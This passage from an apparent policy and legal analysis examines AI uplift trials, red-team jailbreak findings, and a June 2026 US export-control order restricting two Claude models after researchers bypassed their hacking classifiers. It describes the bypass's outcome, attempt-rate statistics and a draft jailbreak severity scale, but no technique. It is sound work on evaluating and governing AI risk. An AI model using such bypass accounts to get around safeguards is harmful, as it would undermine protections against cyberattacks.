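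The main hacking study also found little evidence of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a RAND study for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

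### A doubling that could be luck

Suppose an agency pays for a trial with 150 novices, which is about the size of the laboratory study, and gets this result:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| With the model | 8 | 67 |
| Without the model | 4 | 71 |

The model doubled the success rate, from 5.3% to 10.7%. To find the uncertainty, statisticians work with the logarithm of that ratio, whose standard error is

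√(1/8 − 1/75 + 1/4 − 1/75) ≈ 0.59

Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2 by e^(1.96 × 0.59), or about 3.2, gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 6.4.

The company would point out that this interval includes 1, which would mean the model had no effect, and values below 1, which would mean it hindered people. The whole case rests on four extra successes. If the model made no difference and the same 12 people would have succeeded anyway, a random split would put at least 8 of them in the group with the model about 18% of the time. Researchers normally want that figure to be 5% or lower before they rule out luck. The company might add that a restriction would take the model away from every legitimate user because of a result that could not be published as proof that a drug works.

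The agency would answer that the trial was too small. If the true success rates were 5.3% and 10.7%, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take roughly 400 people in each group. The laboratory trial had the same weakness. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group to finish, and after only 6.6% did, they calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

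The agency could also argue that 95% confidence is a scientific convention, while the usual civil standard of proof is "more likely than not." A simple calculation that starts with no view either way gives about an 88% chance that the model helps people succeed. The pooled analysis of the laboratory trial gave an 85.5% chance that AI helped on a typical task. The company could fairly reply that these figures depend on the starting assumptions, and that showing some increase is not enough under a statute that requires a significant or unreasonable risk.

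The agency has the better argument that the model probably helps, but it should not write that the model doubles the risk, because the company has the better argument about the size of the effect. As the foam-insulation case *Gulf South* showed, a court may reject a precise estimate based on imprecise data. The agency would be safer finding that the model probably helps novices and that the trial cannot exclude a large effect. It could then explain why, under its statute, the severity of a biological attack justifies acting on that evidence.

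### "Not significant" is not "no risk"

A result is "not significant" when the data are compatible with no effect, but the same data may also be compatible with a large effect. The laboratory trial's interval extends to 2.62, so a company could not use the trial to prove that AI less than doubles a novice's chance of success. The hypothetical trial is even less reassuring, since its interval includes a sixfold increase.

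The Supreme Court has refused to strictly require statistical significance in at least one setting. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of a cold remedy for failing to disclose reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that such reports could matter to investors only if they were statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, noting that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant. The case was about what investors would want to know, so an agency could rely on it only by analogy.

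Researchers disagree about how much statistical significance should matter in uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, argues that these studies cannot rely on the traditional significance test and should combine the numbers with observations of how people used the AI. OpenAI noted that the usual methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but missing a real danger could do much more harm. Amazon chose a stricter test than usual. In its study, people who revised chemical plans with the model improved them in some operational respects, but this did not count as material uplift. A company that cites a negative result from such a strict test should expect the agency to ask what the test left out.

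Statistical arguments can also distract from how much uplift affects actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Although this is only a forecast, an agency would need some estimate of this kind to infer the risk to the public from success in a trial.

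### Where opponents will attack

The main studies differ in ways that matter when an agency tries to apply them to a product.

| Study | What participants produced | Safeguards | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written answers | Off for biologists, on for students | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Written plans | Removed | Anthropic |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory results | Safety classifiers off | Active Site, a research organisation; funders included an AI industry body |
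| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans | Pre-release model, before Amazon added specific protections | Amazon |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completed practice attacks | On | RAND, for the British institute |

A written plan is easier to produce than a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the company's own planning trials imperfect proxies because they omit hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. The laboratory trial tested hands-on skill, but participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and it split the process into separate tasks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. An agency should therefore not assume that every simplification makes the danger look smaller.

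Safeguards also complicate the comparison. In the RAND hacking study, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, which may have reduced the measured uplift. Anthropic's trial avoided that problem by removing the safeguards, but this gave it the same limitation as the Zero Energy test. Either choice is acceptable if the agency's claim matches what the study tested.

The choice of participants raises a similar problem. Most of the recent studies tested novices, and Amazon deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill. These results could support a finding about amateurs but would be weak evidence about a foreign intelligence service, which already has experts. The evidence is mixed on whether novices or more skilled people gain more. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more than students, perhaps because of the model version they used, while in RAND's, novices gained more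 than technical users on the easiest attack. GovAI recommends piloting studies of expert uplift now, although they are harder to run.

### Compared with the internet, or with last year's model?

The control groups in the OpenAI, Anthropic and laboratory studies had the internet but no AI. A company defending a new model would prefer a control group that could also use older AI, which would usually make the measured uplift smaller. It could argue that anyone who lost access to the new model could switch to an older one. The company is right if the agency wants to restrict one model, because the restriction can remove only what that model adds to the remaining tools. The internet is a better baseline for a rule covering all comparable models.

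Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of five successive releases raises the success rate by 20%, the rate rises to about 2.5 times its original level (1.2⁵). In Anthropic's trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 1.53 times compared with the internet, and the newer Claude Opus 4 gave 2.53 times. If the two trials were comparable, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 3.7 was only about 1.65 times. An agency could reasonably report both comparisons and explain which one its statute calls for.

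A control group can also have more exposure to AI than intended. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI to study. Excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions, but as AI spreads it will become harder to recruit people who have never learned anything useful from it.

### Results that go out of date

RAND published its hacking study on 28 May 2026. On 25 June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that publicly available AI agents had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, with model usage costing less than $20 in total. Participants in the RAND study had used chatbots from 2025 and had up to eight hours, while the agents ran on Claude models available in April 2026 and did nearly all of the work themselves. An official who relied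 on the May study to show that AI added little danger would have had outdated evidence within a month.

The follow-up was a capability test, since it had no control group and did not measure how novices would use the agents. But the prompts required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. When a model can do the whole job, a novice needs only to install it and ask, so a capability test provides much of the evidence that once required an uplift study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals, which would make this change visible. This reasoning applies less well to laboratory biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work. The RAND challenges also had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that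 AI may be helping defenders too.

Findings of no uplift tend to go out of date faster than findings of uplift. A study that found no uplift from a 2025 model is poor evidence about a much stronger model released a year later. A finding of uplift is more likely to remain relevant, because later models usually keep or improve their abilities. However, the company may have added safeguards since the study. After Amazon found radiological uplift, it changed the model's training and its content filters. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the study was repeated. An agency that cited only the first result would omit important evidence.

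GovAI suggests running randomised trials about every six months, separately from companies' release schedules, which leave too little time for long studies. Agencies could then cite a recent trial together with capability tests of the newest model. They would still have to explain why the trial's result for an older model applies to the newest one.

### Who paid for the study

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. An agency often has to choose between a developer's own study of a model and no study. Walsh warns that people will suspect a conflict of interest when companies fund research on their own models, but adds that independent researchers often cannot get the unreleased or modified versions they need.

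A court or agency can give more weight to a company's finding when it goes against the company's interests. Amazon's report that its model gave people material help with radiological plans is credible partly for that reason. Its report that the problem had gone away favors the company, so the agency should ask for the data from the repeat study. McCaslin and colleagues point out, in discussing Anthropic's trial, that such research is less valuable when outsiders cannot examine the method.

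The laboratory trial had stronger safeguards against industry influence. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI companies, and Anthropic helped sponsor the work through the Forum. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Because the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance and the scorers did not know who had used AI, a sponsor would have had little opportunity to influence the result once the trial began. An agency could use the same precautions to defend its own study if a company objected that it was biased against the industry.

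## Red-team findings and the export-control order of June 2026

Uplift studies can be slow. The laboratory trial in biology ran for eight weeks, whereas a few skilled testers can produce a red-team finding in days or even hours. The Commerce Department learned of one such finding and restricted two Claude models three days after Anthropic released them.

A red-team finding proves that testers got a model to do something at least once, usually something its developer had tried to prevent. If the testers kept the transcript and someone else has repeated the result, the developer will find it hard to deny. But the finding alone doesn't show how often the method works, how much skill it takes, or whether it gives an attacker anything that other tools don't.

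Testers may report a success without saying how many attempts they made. If a team succeeded once in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.3% to 45%. If it succeeded once in 10,000, the upper end is below 0.06%. An agency that knows only that the team succeeded once cannot tell these cases apart. A low success rate can also understate a weakness, because a team may need thousands of attempts to discover a method that then works almost every time. The agency should ask how long the testers searched and how often the method worked once they had found it.

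The export laws the department used in June concern national security and foreign military intelligence, so a jailbreak was only part of what it needed to justify the order.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking.

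Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the British AI Security Institute, outside organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the release. It says none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

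Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The Commerce Department's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

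The shutdown also interrupted independent testing by the AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that, and on 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Lutnick partly lifted them on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends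 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the new letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

So the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. That makes sense if the department was mainly worried about who could use the models. It could check a short list of partners, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and only the safeguards could keep a hostile user from using the underlying model's abilities.

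Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had found. In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement but set no criteria for doing so.

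### What the two legal grounds required

Lutnick's first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act. Under the text published by FindLaw, the Secretary may control the export of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and may use interim controls, such as informing one company that it needs a licence. Subsection (a) sets out the interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging or foundational technologies. The departments involved must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread.

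Marginal risk is therefore nearly part of the statutory test. The jailbreak was weak evidence that the technology was essential. Anthropic provided stronger evidence when it called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A department that wanted to show the technology was essential could have cited that claim.

The department had more trouble with the procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said is-informed letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That does not explain how the models became an identified technology under subsection (a). The department might argue that the word "interim"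 allowed it to act before the models were identified, or that the government had already identified advanced AI in general. The first argument fits poorly with the text, which applies interim controls to technology that has been through the identification process.

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in one of the listed countries (*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*). A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the requirement was close to a ban.

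The regulation doesn't define "unacceptable" or set a standard of proof. The department could have reasoned that a GRU officer might open an account under a false name, use the jailbreak, and get help that the safeguards should have blocked. The Amazon finding is evidence for the jailbreak step. The department would need other evidence that Anthropic's account checks would not stop the officer and that the help would be useful.

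Mayer Brown concluded that public reports of offensive abilities gave the finding of an unacceptable risk a factual basis, but it called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, notes that the department has mostly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department could reply that the regulation covers diversion, and that an account in Germany might be a front for a Russian one. It would still have to explain how a requirement covering every foreign person was limited to "specific exports".

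Both grounds also depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote access to software as outside the rules. The opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, says in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* that the letter is so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

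The government's best reply is that giving someone access to a model is a little like handing over the technology if they can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unpersuasive because the regulations do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

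### The disputed facts

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

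People close to Anthropic denied this. They told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. They also said the company had never refused to fix anything.

A company's attitude is not a reason for control under either legal ground. Refusing to repair a known weakness would matter, because the risk would last longer. But a company's slowness to return calls is not evidence about Russian or Chinese military intelligence, and an official who restricted its model for that reason would be punishing the company.

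Anthropic's main evidence came from running other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Mayer Brown, by contrast, cites public reporting that the bypass gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown ("zero-day") vulnerabilities.

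If the results hold up, they are strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what attackers could already get. They do not show the most the jailbreak could have produced, because Amazon's researchers recorded what they got from Fable 5, and someone else might have used the same method on harder targets. Known vulnerabilities are also a poor way to tell strong models from weak ones, since any of the models might have learned about them in training. Anthropic ran the tests itself, had a large financial stake in the results, and did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it had.

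A more direct test would give the jailbroken Fable 5 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. If Fable 5 tried 50 such tasks and failed them all, testers could be 95% confident that the jailbreak enabled less than about 6% of such tasks. If it succeeded at most of them, the officials would have been right about the danger, regardless of what Haiku 4.5 could do with the original examples.

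Some outside opinion supports Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her and thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

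CAISI's view is awkward for the government because Kessler, asked by the House committee whether BIS had done its own analysis, said that CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments. He also said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call." If Anthropic describes CAISI's opinion correctly, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the strongest safeguards on the market might still leave a risk that officials find unacceptable, and CAISI may have reached its view after 12 June.

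Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone who kept trying. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

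The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon found. The government's claim that the jailbreak gave access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities would, if true, justify much more concern, but officials have not published test results that support it.

### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for "the standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. No court would have required answers to most of the questions, but they make a good checklist for any agency that wants to take regulatory action based on a jailbreak.

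| What the members asked | What has become public |
|---|---|
| Did the department follow the process for identifying an emerging technology? | Kessler said there was no interagency review |
| What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | Lutnick named the risk in his letter but gave no facts |
| Which evaluations and red-team reports did the department use, and who prepared them? | Amazon researchers wrote the report that came before the order; Kessler referred to CAISI |
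| Do other models have the same capability, and did the department test them to the same standard? | Anthropic published results for eight other models |
| Did Anthropic get the facts and a chance to fix the problem first? | The two sides disagree |
| What would it take to lift the restriction, and who decides? | Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic made three commitments |
| Would other developers receive similar letters? | In mid-June the government reportedly had no such plans |

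The members slightly misread the statute when they cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the identification process, which is in subsection (a). The paragraph they cited requires the Secretary to consider restricted countries, end uses and end users when choosing how strict a control should be. This requirement is also relevant because the department chose the same control for users in Canada as for users in China.

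A short finding could have answered these questions. The department could have identified a dangerous task that Mythos 5 could do and available models could not, and reported how often testers got Fable 5 to do it through the jailbreak. It could also have explained why it expected a listed military-intelligence service to get access, and why a narrower order would not work. It could have put anything secret in a classified annex. The members offered to attend a classified meeting.

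Under ordinary review, the department would have had to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, and that would have been the hardest question to avoid.

### What a court could have reviewed

The Commerce Department did not face ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because the export statute exempts actions taken under it. The exemption, in 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), also covers the APA's provisions on rulemaking and formal hearings.

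Civil penalties are an exception. If Anthropic had kept the models running and the department had tried to fine it, the company could have demanded a formal hearing, but it would have had to risk criminal prosecution to get one.

A company can still argue that the department acted ultra vires (beyond its legal powers). Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, explained for the D.C. Circuit how narrow this argument is. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. The department believed Changji used forced labour and put it on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive American exports. Changji denied using forced labour and asked the court to suspend the listing.

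To win, a challenger must show that Congress has barred review only by implication, that there is no other way to get review, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. Changji failed on the last point because the Act lets the department take any other action necessary to carry it out that no law prohibits. Katsas compared the lawsuit to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football. He also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

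Changji also relied on a regulation that required the department to have "specific and articulable facts" before it listed a company. Katsas replied that this kind of review gave a court "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". He doubted that a court could enforce an agency's own regulations in this way.

If a court had applied this reasoning to the June order, Anthropic's tests of weaker models would have been nearly useless, because they were evidence against the order's factual basis. An argument that the worldwide order didn't match section 744.22 would probably have failed too, because the limit to certain countries is in a regulation. *Loper Bright* might not have helped either, since the Supreme Court based its rule of independent judgment on the APA.

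Arguments based on section 4817 itself would have been stronger. One is that the department never identified the models through the required process. Another is that, under subsection (b)(4), the Secretary "may not control" technology described in section 1702(b), which protects informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the export regulations as lacking that protection, but subsection (b)(4) applies it to controls under section 4817 and is at least worded like a clear prohibition. Whether an AI model counts as informational material is unsettled, and this argument would not defeat the military-intelligence ground.

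Anthropic could also have argued that an order with no stated evidence and almost no notice violated its constitutional right to due process. Changji made a due-process claim but did not base its request for a suspension on it, so the appeals court did not decide the claim.

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It filed suit in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the export statute, the emergency economic powers law and the APA.

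TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes two more of Legion's arguments. One was that no export classification covers access to a hosted model, a legal point that a court might have considered. The other was that all frontier models can review code for vulnerabilities. That may have been the best objection to the department's evidence, but under *Changji* a judge would probably have had to ignore it.

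No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that the government had acted "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A department may be able to avoid a ruling for a long time by lifting an order before a judge decides the case and then reimposing it.

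Congress could repeal this exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on agency procedure, recommended repealing the same exemption in the previous export statute. It accepted that exports are a sensitive subject and wanted Congress to design court review that would not burden foreign policy. Congress instead included an exemption in the 2018 Act.

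### Scoring a jailbreak

During the dispute, Anthropic and officials used the word "jailbreak" for very different degrees of danger. Anthropic now distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets past the safeguards, but only to make the model fulfil requests that the company had blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies the June finding as minor, while officials described something close to a universal jailbreak.

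Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Spencer Fane compares it to the system security experts use to score software vulnerabilities. The draft has four criteria, and the two accounts of the June finding would score very differently on the first two.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | On the officials' account | On Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
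| Capability gain | The user gets far beyond existing tools | High, because it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5 | Low, because weaker models did the same work |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | High | Low, because it unlocked one borderline behaviour |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Probably high | Unclear, because the technique was simple but the work was defensive |
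| Discoverability | People can easily find or obtain the technique | Probably high, because several companies found a workaround within days | Unclear, but Amazon needed at most three days |

Anthropic's officials tried to reassure the government by saying that the jailbreak was relatively simple. But under the third criterion, a technique that works on the first or second try scores high. A simple technique is harmless only if it leads to nothing new, so the first criterion matters most.

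Anthropic's June proposal did not include a formula for combining the scores. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 4, and the scores under Anthropic's account are 1, 1, 3 and 3. Adding them gives 8 out of 16, which looks moderate, but multiplying them gives 9 out of 256, which looks trivial. If the scores under the officials' account are 4, 4, 3 and 3, the sum is 14 and the product is 144. Multiplying seems better because a bypass that everyone can find is not dangerous if it gives attackers nothing they don't already have.

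An agency should check its statute before using the total. The concern under section 744.22 is use by a military-intelligence service with expert hackers. A technique that took specialist knowledge to find would score low on discoverability, but the GRU could still find it if it had the specialists. In a consumer-protection case, ease and discoverability would matter more, because they affect how many ordinary criminals could use the technique.

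The companies writing the scale have an interest in its results. Anthropic's best evidence in June was on capability gain, the first criterion. An agency could still use the scale to organise its reasons if it did its own scoring. A company that had helped write the criteria would then find it awkward to argue that a high score meant nothing.

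## Obtaining the results and putting them in the record

Before an agency can score a jailbreak, it has to get the result and find out how the testers produced it. In June 2026 the public learned about Amazon's finding from news reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had justified its order with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Under the export statute, the Commerce Department largely did not have to show more, but an agency facing ordinary review needs documents. It can get them from five main sources.

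| Source | How independent it is | What a challenger will attack |
|---|---|---|
| The company's system card | Not independent | Selective tests, missing details of method |
| Voluntary testing by CAISI | Independent of the company, less so of the White House | Political pressure, unpublished methods |
| A compulsory demand | The company ran the tests, but the agency chose the questions | The agency's power to ask |
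| The agency's own contractor | Independent of the company, but the agency pays | Mistakes in the tests, the choice of task |
| Outside researchers | Usually independent of both, but often reliant on companies for access | Funding, missing logs, the version tested |

A system card costs the agency nothing, and the company can hardly deny its own figures. But McCaslin and colleagues found that these reports often omit basic details of their methods. OpenAI, for example, changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can compare the scores only if the company documents such changes. An agency also can't assume that the tests were honest. In the 1970s, federal investigators found that the largest private pesticide-testing laboratory in the United States had produced fraudulent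 data, and this cast doubt on the safety of hundreds of products already on sale.

CAISI's testers have no stake in a model's sales. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI's independence from the White House is less clear. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that the government dismissed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, soon after he took the job. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation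 and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In November CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A company could argue that CAISI had found what the President's advisers wanted. Courts usually presume that officials act in good faith, so the company would need stronger evidence than this reporting arrangement, such as an email asking for a different score.

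Publication has become a problem too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, but by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Other people can use and criticise a published evaluation. For example, Senator Budd could cite CAISI's 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek in *CAISI Letter* (2026), which urged the administration to draw on public and private testing capacity.

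Some agencies can demand results. The FTC can order companies to file special reports, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information, if Congress has renewed it. An agency that sends the same questions to ten or more companies generally needs approval from the White House budget office, but fewer than ten companies make the most advanced models.

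A demand for information normally produces only the results of tests a company has already run, but the chemicals law lets the EPA order companies to run new ones. The EPA has also used that law to collect existing health and safety studies, including those from product research, to decide what testing was still needed. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models.

An agency that hires its own contractor can choose the task to fit the statute and keep all the logs, but it also becomes responsible for the contractor's mistakes. Without the company's help, the contractor can test only the public version of a closed model, which is useful for judging safeguards but may not show the model's full ability. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Even when a company gives them special access, a US agency cannot easily make a foreign organization such as the AI Security Institute hand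 over its transcripts.

The strongest record would combine results from different sources. If a system card reports that a model can break into a type of network, and the agency's contractor gets the same result through an ordinary customer account, the company cannot easily blame the result on either tester.

### The order of 2 June and the secret framework

Ten days before the government restricted the two Claude models, it set up a process that could have supplied better evidence. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

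Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes that it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release.

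Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

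The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

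Critics on the left and the right made similar objections. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June export controls implicitly threatened every other developer. Its best evidence is the launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a wider release in July. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

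The Cato Institute dislikes licensing but considers the secret process worse in some ways than a formal one, because an agency created by Congress to approve models would have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Cato also thinks companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case only weakly supports this, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before release and still received the order.

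The government's main argument for secrecy is national security. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) gives the same reason for the halt to CAISI's reports. There is also a sound technical argument, which is that developers can train on public test questions, and a developer that knows the threshold can aim for a score just below it. Companies may also share more if their rivals cannot read the results.

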